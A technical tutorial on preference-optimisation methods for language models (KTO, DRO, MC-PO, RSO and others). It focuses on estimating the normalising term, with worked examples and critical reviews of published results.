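Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on single responses are worth using when they are much more plentiful than comparisons, or when they come from real users whose requests no comparison dataset covers. KTO and BCO suit these labels best, and BCO is the safer choice if the good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompts. DRO suits numerical scores, preferably with several responses to many of the prompts. NCA and SPPO need several responses to each prompt, and SPPO also needs a preference model.

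Developers who already have preference pairs are usually better off keeping them paired, because the normalising term then cancels without extra computation. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier pairs. Their results on noisy public datasets support trying both methods.

Batch size matters for KTO because each processor estimates the reference point from the examples it handles at one time. Each processor needs at least two examples, but an average of two log-ratios is very noisy. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 8 to 128 examples per update, but splitting these across many processors can still leave only a few on each.

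"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends setting the weights on good and bad examples, λ_D and λ_U, so that λ_D times the number of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. A lower ratio may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more. The weights do not correct for differences between prompts. The paper also recommends a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, up to ten times the best rate for DPO. If the implicit rewards of good and bad examples fall together, the rate is probably too high.

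Each stand-in can be checked on a few hundred prompts:

| Method | Stand-in | Sign that it is badly off |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Average log-ratio of mismatched pairs | The KL divergence, measured on fresh samples from the policy, is far from z₀ or varies widely between prompts |
| BCO | Midpoint of good and bad implicit rewards | For some kinds of prompt, good and bad responses all fall on the same side of δ |
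| NCA | Part of the score, with weights from K responses | Leaving out one response changes the estimate of Z(x) greatly |
| SPPO | η/2 | The logarithm of the average exp(ηP(y)) is far above η/2 |
| DRO | Learned V(x) | V(x) lies outside the possible range of β log Z(x) |

The range for DRO follows from the definition of Z(x), which puts β log Z(x) between the average reward of the reference model's responses and the highest possible reward. In the example, these are 1.1 and 2. A value of V(x) inside the range can still be wrong, so a second check is useful where a prompt has two scored responses. At the optimum, r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals β log Z(x) for both responses. If the two values differ widely, the policy has not yet fitted the rewards. If they agree with each other but not with V(x), the value network is inaccurate.

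## Sampling rejected responses to estimate the normaliser

DRO learns the normalising term with a second network. A normaliser can also be estimated from samples, and Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that DPO already does this. In their reading, DPO uses each rejected response as a sample to estimate Z_θ(x), the constant that normalises a distribution built from the current policy. Statisticians have long studied which samples estimate such a constant well, and under this reading their work suggests choosing hard negatives, the rejected responses that the current policy scores highly. Monte-Carlo-based preference optimisation (MC-PO) does this. It did better than DPO in their experiments, but the argument for it has gaps.

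### Maximum likelihood with an unknown constant

The argument starts from the distribution introduced earlier,

p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)) / Z_θ(x),

where r̂(x,y) is the implicit reward and μ is the proposal distribution. Chen, Liu and colleagues treat the chosen response y₀ as a sample from the optimal policy π* and fit p_θ to it by maximum likelihood. Since μ does not depend on θ, this means minimising

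−r̂(x,y₀) + log Z_θ(x).

The first term is easy to compute. For the second, differentiating Z_θ(x) = Σ_y μ(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)) gives

∇ log Z_θ(x) = Σ_y [μ(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)) / Z_θ(x)] ∇r̂(x,y) = E_{y∼p_θ}[∇r̂(x,y)].

Training therefore raises the implicit reward of the chosen response and lowers the average implicit reward of responses drawn from p_θ. Computing this average exactly requires summing over all possible responses, and nobody can sample from p_θ directly.

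### Noise-contrastive estimation and contrastive divergence

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen developed around 2010, turns the problem into classification. A model is trained to distinguish real data from noise drawn from a known distribution, and it can only do this well by learning how the real data are distributed. The original version, on which NCA builds, classifies one sample at a time and must also learn the normalising constant.

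Ranking NCE avoids this by mixing one real sample y₀ with M noise samples from μ and training the model to pick out the real one. If the real sample came from p_θ, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is y₀:

[p_θ(y₀|x)/μ(y₀|x)] / Σ_{i=0}^{M} [p_θ(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x)] = exp(r̂(x,y₀)) / Σ_{i=0}^{M} exp(r̂(x,y_i)).

Both Z_θ(x) and μ cancel. The negative logarithm is the loss

L(θ) = −r̂(x,y₀) + log Σ_{i=0}^{M} exp(r̂(x,y_i)).

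This is the maximum-likelihood loss with a sum over M + 1 samples in place of Z_θ(x). In the three-response example, let B be the chosen response and A and C the noise. At the optimal implicit rewards of 0.671, −0.329 and −1.329, the exponentials are 1.956, 0.720 and 0.265. The model picks B with probability 0.665, so the loss is 0.408.

Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2002, approximates the gradient instead. One sample from p_θ would give an unbiased estimate of ∇ log Z_θ(x). A Markov chain, which moves from one response to another in random steps, can supply such samples if it runs for long enough. Hinton's method shortens this process by starting the chain at the real sample and stopping after one or a few steps. *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020) describes this as an adaptive form of NCE, because the negatives depend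 on the model and become harder to tell from real data as it improves.

Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024), in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, prove that the two methods coincide for one particular step: draw M samples from μ, then pick one of the M + 1 responses with probability

w_i = exp(r̂(x,y_i)) / Σ_{j=0}^{M} exp(r̂(x,y_j)).

Averaging over the pick, instead of actually making it, gives exactly the gradient of the ranking NCE loss,

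−∇r̂(x,y₀) + Σ_{i=0}^{M} w_i ∇r̂(x,y_i).

The sum includes y₀. Plain importance sampling leaves it out, and for a fixed set of samples the loss then has no lower bound, because the model can always reduce the loss by giving the noise samples lower scores. In density-estimation tests with 20 noise samples, Olmin and colleagues obtained much better fits with y₀ in the sum. On one dataset, the log-likelihood was 0.617 with y₀ and −3.93 without it. On the two highest-dimensional datasets, training without y₀ was too unstable to report.

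They also compared noise distributions in a test with five-dimensional Gaussians. Noise from the current model worked best, and a learned proposal that imitated the model did much better than noise from the exact data distribution, contrary to the usual advice to make the noise resemble the real data. This result is the main theoretical support for hard negatives.

### DPO and InfoNCA as special cases

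With one rejected response, the ranking NCE loss is −log σ(r̂(x,y₀) − r̂(x,y₁)), which is the DPO loss. With several, it is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability that the chosen response ranks first. The loss is therefore not new, and the sampling argument is mainly useful for choosing which responses to put into it.

Chen, He and colleagues, who proposed NCA, also derived a version for scored responses, called InfoNCA. Suppose one of K responses came from the optimal policy and the rest from the reference model. The rewards then determine how likely each response is to be the one from the optimal policy, and InfoNCA trains the implicit rewards to give the same probabilities:

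−Σᵢ qᵢ log[exp(r̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(r̂ⱼ)], where qᵢ is the same softmax weight as in NCA.

For rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and α = 1, the targets q are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. As α approaches zero, the best response gets all the weight and the loss becomes ranking NCE, or DPO if K = 2.

The exact objective divides exp(rᵢ/α) by Z(x), which InfoNCA estimates from the K responses. An error in this estimate only multiplies the loss for that set of responses by a constant, so the implicit rewards that minimise it stay the same. In NCA, the same error would shift the target.

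Trained on UltraFeedback, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-bench and 92.35% on AlpacaEval, ahead of both NCA and DPO. Using four responses per prompt instead of two raised its AlpacaEval score from 90.7% to 92.4%, although with three it was 90.2%. Training DPO on all six pairs of the four responses gave 7.38 on MT-bench and 90.29% on AlpacaEval, about the same as DPO with one pair.

### MC-PO: drawing a hard negative

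MC-PO needs a chosen response and several rejected candidates for each prompt. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the implicit reward of every candidate under the current policy.
2. Convert these rewards into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Draw one candidate.
4. Train on the chosen response and the drawn candidate with the DPO loss.

The candidates stay the same throughout, so MC-PO generates no text during training, but the probabilities change with the policy.

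Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.4 and there are four rejected candidates, P to S.

| Candidate | Implicit reward | exp(r̂) | Chance of being drawn | DPO weight if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 2.460 | 0.557 | 0.622 |
| Q | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.250 | 0.426 |
| R | −0.6 | 0.549 | 0.124 | 0.269 |
| S | −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.068 | 0.168 |

The random number 0.62 lies between 0.557 and 0.807, so it selects Q. The margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. If the draw had selected P, which the policy wrongly scores above the chosen response, the loss would have been 0.974.

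The published algorithm also includes the chosen response in the softmax, where it would have a probability of 0.253. Drawing it as the rejected response would pair it with itself and give a zero gradient, so an implementation should exclude it or draw again.

Chen, Liu and colleagues describe the draw as proportional to the response's log-likelihood under the policy, but the formula uses the log-ratio. A response therefore gets no extra weight for already being likely under the reference model. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and the draw is uniform. How soon that changes depends on β, which they set to 0.01. If the implicit rewards in the table came from a run at β = 0.1, the same log-ratios at β = 0.01 would give probabilities of 0.278, 0.257, 0.239 and 0.226. At this β, the draw noticeably favours hard negatives only once the log-ratios differ by tens of units.

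### Results

The experiments used three starting models. Two of them, Mistral-7B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, had been through only supervised fine-tuning. These two were trained on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from various language models. The top-ranked response was the chosen one. The 2025 version of the paper removed the second-ranked response to reduce label noise, leaving five candidates for the rejected responses.

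The third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated six responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the best. The other methods received a randomly drawn rejected response. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three random seeds for each method. The table gives the average win rate against GPT-4, as judged by Mistral-Large, with standard deviations over the seeds.

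| Model and benchmark | DPO | Best of the other baselines | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 24.27 (CPO) | 30.86 ± 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 49.66 (CPO) | 52.75 ± 2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 33.71 (SimPO) | 35.84 ± 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 60.69 (SimPO) | 63.77 ± 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 65.28 (CPO) | 66.90 ± 0.74 |
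| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.88 ± 0.79 | 77.92 (CPO) | 76.71 ± 0.24 |

MC-PO beat DPO in all six comparisons and varied less between seeds in each. The largest gains, on Mistral, are the least certain. DPO's Arena-Hard average there has a standard error of 6.9 points (three seeds, standard deviation 11.88), so the 10.7-point gain could be partly luck. (The paper's text gives the Mistral gains as 4.5 and 9 points, but they are 5.8 and 10.7 when calculated from its table.) The Llama-3.1-8B-SFT gains of 2.1 and 3.5 points are a better guide to what a developer might expect.

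The comparison with some other methods is weaker. Chen, Liu and colleagues fixed β at 0.01 for every method that had such a parameter and set SimPO's γ to 10, so SimPO's settings were far outside the ranges that Meng and colleagues used.

Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the low diversity of its candidate responses. If all six responses come from one model and resemble each other, it matters little which one is sampled.

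They also varied how many rejected responses enter the loss, using Llama-3.1-8B-SFT.

| Rejected responses in the loss | Random, AlpacaEval 2 | MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 | Random, Arena-Hard | MC-PO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.74 | 35.84 | 60.25 | 63.77 |
| 2 | 33.73 | 36.73 | 61.53 | 64.53 |
| 3 | 34.36 | 37.40 | 61.16 | 66.16 |

Another baseline paired the chosen response with each rejected one and trained on all the pairs with DPO. This gave 34.18 and 59.62 but quadrupled the training time, while MC-PO takes only about 30% longer than DPO.

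The Max variant always took the candidate with the highest weight, and the Min variant always took the one with the lowest. With five good candidates, Max did about as well as the random draw. Min did worst and varied most between seeds. Both MC-PO and Max did worse as Chen, Liu and colleagues removed the better candidates from the dataset.

A final test added a corrupted candidate, made by swapping two tokens of the chosen response. Always using it as the rejected response gave win rates of only 1.08 and 3.17. With the corrupted candidate in the pool, random selection reached 23.62 and 50.51, and MC-PO reached 28.98 and 58.09. Chen, Liu and colleagues call MC-PO robust to such noise, but it still lost 6.9 and 5.7 points. It is also unclear why MC-PO's sampling would avoid a near-copy of the chosen response, whose log-ratio should rise along with the original's. Perhaps after a few updates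 against the copy, the policy assigns the swapped tokens very low probability.

### The online version

The 2025 version of the paper also tests OnMC-PO, which splits training into three parts. At the start of each part, the current policy generates new responses, the judge model picks the best as the chosen response, and MC-PO samples the rejected one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate from 66.90 to 72.63 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.71 to 77.71 on Arena-Hard. For Mistral, it made almost no difference.

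The more relevant comparison is online DPO with randomly drawn rejected responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues report that it scored 72.63 on AlpacaEval 2, the same as OnMC-PO. Unless that is a copying error, the whole gain on this benchmark came from the new responses, and choosing hard negatives added nothing. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored only 73.28, below even offline DPO.

### Which normaliser, and which policy?

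The samples in MC-PO estimate Z_θ(x), not the partition function Z(x). With μ = π_ref,

Z_θ(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^β.

At β = 1, Z_θ(x) is always 1, so it has no gradient. Maximum likelihood then reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, without needing rejected ones. For β between 0 and 1, Z_θ(x) is at most 1. In the three-response example, the policy (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) has a Z_θ of 0.947 at β = 0.5. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 has a Z_θ of 0.839, while Z(x) is 20.27.

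There is a bigger problem with what the maximum-likelihood fit produces. Suppose μ = π_ref and training succeeds completely, so that p_θ = π*. Then exp(r̂) is proportional to exp(r/β), and since r̂ is β times the log-ratio,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β²).

This is the optimal policy for a penalty of β², not β. With β = 0.5, it gives response B a probability of 0.970 instead of 0.808. The two policies agree only at β = 1, where there is no need to estimate the normaliser.

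DPO's own derivation reaches the same loss without this problem. It assumes that annotators compare two given responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The maximum-likelihood argument instead assumes that the chosen response is sampled from π* and the rejected one from μ. The reward difference divided by β then determines which response is the chosen one, so the data imply a stronger preference.

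### Does the softmax count twice?

The ranking NCE gradient pushes down hard negatives more because it weights each response by w_i. One way to estimate this gradient is to draw a response with probability w_i and push it down with full strength. MC-PO draws with probability w_i but then uses the DPO loss, which multiplies the push by the DPO weight, so the policy's score counts in both the draw and the loss.

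For candidates P to S, the shares of the total downward push are:

| Candidate | Random draw with DPO loss | All four in the loss | MC-PO draw with DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 42% | 56% | 70% |
| Q | 29% | 25% | 21% |
| R | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| S | 11% | 7% | 2% |

Double weighting can also change the solution that training converges to. Suppose many annotators pick the best of A, B and C according to the Plackett-Luce model, and the draw includes the chosen response, as in the published algorithm. When the implicit rewards are correct up to a constant, the pair with B chosen and C drawn has probability 0.665 × 0.090. The reverse pair has the same probability, so updates with a weight of 1 would cancel, as they should. But the DPO loss gives the first pair a weight of 0.119 and the reverse pair 0.881, which shrinks the margin between B and C. The updates balance only when every margin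 is half the true reward difference.

With a single ranking per prompt, as in Nectar, there is no such balance point, and double weighting concentrates training on the hardest candidates. This may be useful, but it does not make the gradient estimate more accurate.

The choice of sampler can also affect plain DPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO has a unique optimum for any sampling distribution that covers all the responses. At this optimum, each response's predicted and actual win rates are equal when averaged over competing responses drawn from the same distribution. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the true rewards satisfy this condition for any distribution, but otherwise the optimum depends on the sampler.

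For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If we sample all three equally often, their optimal implicit rewards are equal. If we sample C twice as often as each of the others, B's implicit reward is 0.2 above C's and A's is 0.2 below C's. When the sampler follows the current policy, this optimum keeps changing during training.

### The unbiasedness results

Chen, Liu and colleagues support their approach with two propositions about unbiased estimates of ∇ log Z_θ(x). One requires the chosen response to come from p_θ. That proposition is correct, but under its condition the expected gradient of the whole loss is zero, because −∇r̂(x,y₀) also averages to −∇ log Z_θ(x). Olmin and colleagues, who proved the general result, take the condition to describe late training, when the model nearly matches the data.

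The 2025 version of the MC-PO paper uses this proposition to explain why online methods do better than offline ones, but that explanation doesn't work. Online training improves the policy because a judge picks the best of several responses, so the chosen response is deliberately not a typical sample from the model.

The other proposition sets μ equal to p_θ. Since p_θ is μ multiplied by exp(r̂)/Z_θ, the two can be equal only if every response has the same implicit reward. If μ covers all responses, the policy must then equal the reference model, which happens only at the start of training. Olmin and colleagues avoid this contradiction by defining their model separately from the proposal. Even then, the expected gradient is only M/(M + 1) times the true one, or half of it with a single rejected response, though a higher learning rate corrects for this.

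One could repair the argument by using π_ref exp(r̂) as the unnormalised model and letting μ be any other distribution. Each exponential in the loss would then need a correction factor of π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x). With one rejected response, the loss would no longer be DPO's unless μ = π_ref. The factor would also be hard to compute for Nectar, whose responses come from a mixture of models that includes GPT-4.

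### What remains of the case for hard negatives

The experiments support a more modest claim, that when the candidates are diverse, the policy learns more from a rejected response it currently scores highly than from a random one. The DPO gradient explains this without any normaliser. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has a weight near zero, so training on it changes the policy little. This accounts for the poor results of Min sampling. It also accounts for Max doing about as well as the draw, even though always taking the highest weight does not give an unbiased estimate. If better estimates of log Z_θ(x) were the cause, adding random responses should also have helped, but going from one to three raised DPO's scores by less than a point.

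Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) applied ranking NCE online to mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It samples eight solutions to each problem from the previous policy, and the loss compares every top-scoring solution with all the lower-scoring ones. The negatives become harder as the policy improves, without any special selection.

ReNCE averaged 63.0% on six benchmarks. A partly online form of DPO averaged 57.8%, the standard reinforcement learning method GRPO 60.3% and its refinement DAPO 61.8%. Almost 90% of ReNCE's lead over DPO came from AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of 30 competition problems. ReNCE was also trained only on problems where at least half the solutions were wrong. Zhang and Stratos found that this filter helped ReNCE considerably, and DPO was trained without it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect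 of the loss by itself.

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models that process images. It keeps the text response fixed and uses three wrong images as negatives, selected to be difficult and different from one another. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this improved on the starting model by an average of 30.1% across benchmarks, compared with 22.2% for three random images and 21.1% for ordinary DPO on text. Nearly all the benefit of the extra images therefore came from selecting them carefully.

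Their derivation cancels Z(x) as in DPO, but the normalising terms do not cancel here because the image is part of the prompt and each image has its own term. Their gradient formula does divide each negative's weight by the probability of sampling it, a correction that MC-PO's draw lacks.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that the rejected response often matters less once it differs enough from the chosen one. The results above are compatible with this. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, hard negatives added 2.7 points to offline DPO, and new responses from the current policy added another 5.7.

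### Rejection sampling: moving the data towards the optimal policy

The maximum-likelihood argument assumes that chosen responses come from π*, but in Nectar they are just the best of seven responses from other models. Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) tries to supply responses that really do come from π*. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, first train a reward model on human preferences. They then draw responses from the reference model and accept each with probability

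exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. The chance of drawing and accepting a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), so accepted responses follow π* and nobody needs to know Z(x).

With β = 1 in the three-response example, the acceptance probabilities for A, B and C are 0.368, 1 and 0.135. Their shares of the accepted responses are 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053, which match π*. The overall acceptance rate is 0.511, which equals Z(x)/exp(r_max/β). Multiplying it by exp(2) gives Z(x) = 3.776, so the acceptance rate can be used to estimate the partition function.

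In practice, Liu and colleagues generated 64 candidates per prompt and kept eight. They recalculated r_max as they removed accepted responses, so the eight are only approximately samples from π*. They then grouped the eight into pairs, labelled each pair with the reward model and trained with the DPO loss. Both responses in a pair come from the estimated optimal policy, which would leave NCE with nothing to distinguish, but RSO can still learn from the pair because the reward model labels one response as preferred.

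They compared three sources of pairs for a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The judge's figures are win rates against the dataset's own responses, and the human figures show how often raters chose a model's output as the best of the three.

| Source of pairs | Summaries, PaLM 2 judge | Summaries, humans | Dialogues, PaLM 2 judge | Dialogues, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
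| Samples from the fine-tuned model | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of rejection sampling, since both use the same reward model for labels. Rejection sampling added 2.8 points on summaries and 1.4 on dialogues when PaLM 2 was the judge. Human raters saw a much larger difference. For dialogues, most of the improvement in PaLM 2's scores came from replacing old pairs with the model's own responses. For summaries, using all 64 samples in a knockout tournament reached 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9% with eight samples.

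With an 11-billion-parameter policy, rejection sampling added 0.4 points on summaries and 3.5 on dialogues. Here too, the theory matches the experiment only loosely, because Liu and colleagues used β = 0.5 for sampling and a coefficient of 0.05 in the loss, which correspond to different optimal policies.

RSO needs a good reward model and enough compute to generate dozens of responses per prompt, but it improves both responses in each pair. MC-PO improves only the rejected response and uses much less compute. It suits a developer who already has several ranked responses per prompt from different models.

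Logging the largest draw probability for each prompt is useful during an MC-PO run. If it stays near one divided by the number of candidates, MC-PO is DPO with extra computation. If it rises quickly, the selected responses are worth reading. Training against a response that the policy scores highly and that is labelled worse may usefully correct the policy, but the response may also be good and the label wrong.

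## Finding the normalising term from reward scores

RSO's acceptance rate gives an estimate of Z(x) because a reward model scores every sample. With a reward model, or an automatic checker that marks answers right or wrong, a developer can also estimate Z(x) directly by drawing n responses to a prompt from the reference model, scoring them and averaging exp(r/β). Since Z(x) stays fixed during training, one good estimate per prompt would last for the whole run. The policy could then learn from single scored responses, without needing a second response to cancel Z(x). However, the plain average can be very inaccurate, so most practical methods use a quantity that is easier to estimate.

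### How many samples the plain average needs

In the three-response example with β = 1, a single draw of exp(r/β) has a relative variance (variance divided by the squared mean) of 0.42. Averaging n draws divides this by n, so about 42 draws estimate Z(x) to within roughly 10%.

Scores from a reward model can be much worse behaved. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any number t, the average of exp(tr) is then exp(t²/2). Setting t = 1/β gives Z = exp(1/(2β²)), and setting t = 2/β gives the average square, exp(2/β²). The relative variance of one draw is

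exp(2/β²) / exp(1/β²) − 1 = exp(1/β²) − 1.

| β | Relative variance | Draws for a 10% error | True β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 172 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 53.6 | 5,360 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^45 | 5 |

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) derive the same formula in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* and say that β = 0.1 would require about 10^40 samples per prompt. Their expression, exp(100), is about 2,700 times larger, but neither number is feasible.

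Training uses β log Z(x), and taking the logarithm shrinks the error, but it is still large. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the estimate of β log Z(x) can't exceed the highest reward in the sample. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the highest of ten averages about 1.5, while the true β log Z(x) at β = 0.1 is 5. Only one response in 3.5 million has a reward that high. Half of Z(x) comes from rewards above 10, which occur about once in 10^23 draws. Small samples therefore nearly always give an estimate that is far too low, and the training objective then favours raising the probability of too many responses.

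The number of samples needed to estimate Z(x) depends mainly on the spread of the rewards divided by β. If a reward model's scores for a prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.02, the relative variance at β = 0.1 would be 0.04, and a few samples would be enough. But the optimal policy would then be only slightly better than the reference model, with an average reward a fifth of a standard deviation higher. In the case that needs 10^43 samples, the optimal policy's average reward is ten standard deviations higher. Estimating Z(x) is infeasible when the optimal policy relies on responses that the reference model almost never produces, and ordinary training would not reach such a policy even if Z(x) were known.

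### Right-or-wrong rewards are easier

An automatic checker typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model answers correctly with probability p, then

Z(x) = 1 − p + p exp(1/β).

At p = 0.2, β log Z(x) is 0.41 for β = 0.5 and 0.84 for β = 0.1. The relative variance of one draw is at most (1 − p)/p for any β, which is 4 here, so with 16 samples the relative error of Z(x) is at most about 50%. At β = 0.1, this changes β log Z(x) by about 0.05, which is small compared with the reward difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer.

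The estimate is less accurate for hard questions. If each sampled answer has probability p = 0.02 of being right, the true value of β log Z(x) at β = 0.1 is 0.61. However, 72% of groups of 16 answers contain no right answer, and the estimate is then 0. If the group contains one right answer, the estimate is 0.72.

### Borrowing responses from the rest of the batch

Drawing extra responses for every prompt is expensive, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, try to avoid it. Their method, variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR), is supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each response:

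−[exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)] log π_θ(y|x).

If the responses come from the reference model and the weights are exact, the policy with the lowest average loss is π*. To estimate Z(x) for prompt xᵢ, VAR reuses all B responses in the batch, most of which answer other prompts:

Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σⱼ π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ) exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β).

This formula lacks an importance weight. The reference model generated yⱼ in response to xⱼ, so the formula should divide each term by π_ref(yⱼ|xⱼ). Du and colleagues omit the division by assuming that the responses are spread uniformly over all possible texts. Even under that assumption, the sum would have to be multiplied by the number of possible texts, and real responses are far from uniform.

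Suppose that every response has a log-probability of −30 given its own prompt and −90 given any other. The term for yᵢ then makes up almost the whole sum, unless the rewards differ enormously. Dividing exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β) by the sum cancels the reward and leaves a weight of B/π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ), or about 10^13 times B. Weights that large would make training fail, so the code presumably differs from the printed formula.

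The correct importance weight would remove the factor of 10^13, but the estimate would still not be useful. The term for yᵢ would become exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β)/B and the other terms would still be close to zero, so the reward would cancel again and every response would get the weight B. Responses to other prompts contain almost no information about Z(x), so a useful estimate needs several responses to the same prompt.

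Du and colleagues compared the two ways of estimating Z(x), using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. VAR averaged 68.42 with eight responses from the batch, 68.32 with eight responses drawn specially for each prompt, and 67.49 with only two from the batch. They conclude that the batch estimate is good. It is more likely that the scores are close because this loss hardly depends on Z(x), since an error that is the same for every response to a prompt only changes how much that prompt counts. The reward weights may not have mattered much either. For this test, Du and colleagues trained VAR only on the highest-scored of four responses to each prompt, and the main results omit plain supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, so they don't show whether the weights helped. VAR did beat DPO, which averaged 57.44, below the untrained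 model's 61.80.

### Using the mean reward instead

Many reinforcement learning methods already draw a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with the group's average. The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used this average in place of β log Z(x). With π_t for the policy that wrote the responses and r̄ for their mean reward, the loss is

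½ [log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − r̄)/β]².

The mean reward is close to β log Z(x) when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards. At the small values of β used in practice, the mean can be far too low. For the question with 20% success, the mean is 0.2 at every β, while β log Z(x) is 0.84 at β = 0.1. Using the mean, the target set by the loss is for right answers to become exp(8) = 2,981 times as likely, which would give them a total probability of 596. No policy can reach this target, so training ends in a compromise.

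Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the compromise is. Write ρ for the new probability of a response divided by its old one. Minimising the loss while keeping the probabilities normalised gives

log ρ + (λ/β²) ρ = (r − r̄)/β,

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add to one. Without the second term on the left, this would be the unreachable target. That term grows in proportion to ρ, so it mainly restrains the responses that gain the most. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximises

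E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_t) − (λ/(2β)) χ²(π ‖ π_t),

where χ² is the average of (ρ − 1)² over the old policy's responses. Replacing β log Z(x) with the mean reward thus has the same effect as adding a second penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, λ/β approaches p(1 − p) as β shrinks, so this penalty remains even when the KL penalty has almost gone.

Solving the equations for the question with 20% success gives:

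| β | β log Z | Mean reward | Success after an exact update | Success with the mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 64.9% | 53.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 99.98% | 90.8% |

The approximation makes each update more conservative, especially on hard questions. At small β, the approximate update multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by about exp(−p/β), which stays close to 1 when the success rate p is low. The exact update multiplies it by about exp(−1/β)/p.

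Using the mean reward is more cautious, which helps when the group is small. With β = 0.1 and 16 samples for the earlier question with 2% success, both methods set every target log-ratio to zero if all 16 answers are wrong. If one is right, estimating Z(x) from the group lowers the target for the other 15 to −7.2, while using the mean reward lowers it only to −0.6. With estimated Z(x), a single lucky answer can therefore make the policy far less likely to produce any of the others.

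This matches what Xu and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen models on mathematics with 16 responses per question. The version that estimated Z(x) was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β. With the mean reward, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.6% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, compared with 13.8% for GRPO. A method that drew fresh responses before every update reached 18.5% but took 4.6 times as long per token.

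On a 30-billion-parameter model, the mean-reward method scored 44.0% and GRPO scored 32.2%. However, GSPO, a variant of GRPO designed to be stable on models of this type, also scored 44.0%. The gap between the mean-reward method and GRPO may therefore be due more to GRPO's instability than to the normalising term.

### Trajectory balance and learned partition networks

Another option is to learn log Z(x) with a second network, as DRO does. Researchers working on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to a reward, arrived at nearly the same loss and named it trajectory balance:

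[log Z_φ(x) + log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]².

Here Z_φ(x) is the output of the second network. Multiplying the loss by β²/2 gives the DRO loss. The main difference is that DRO trains on a fixed dataset, while the trajectory-balance methods sample new responses throughout training.

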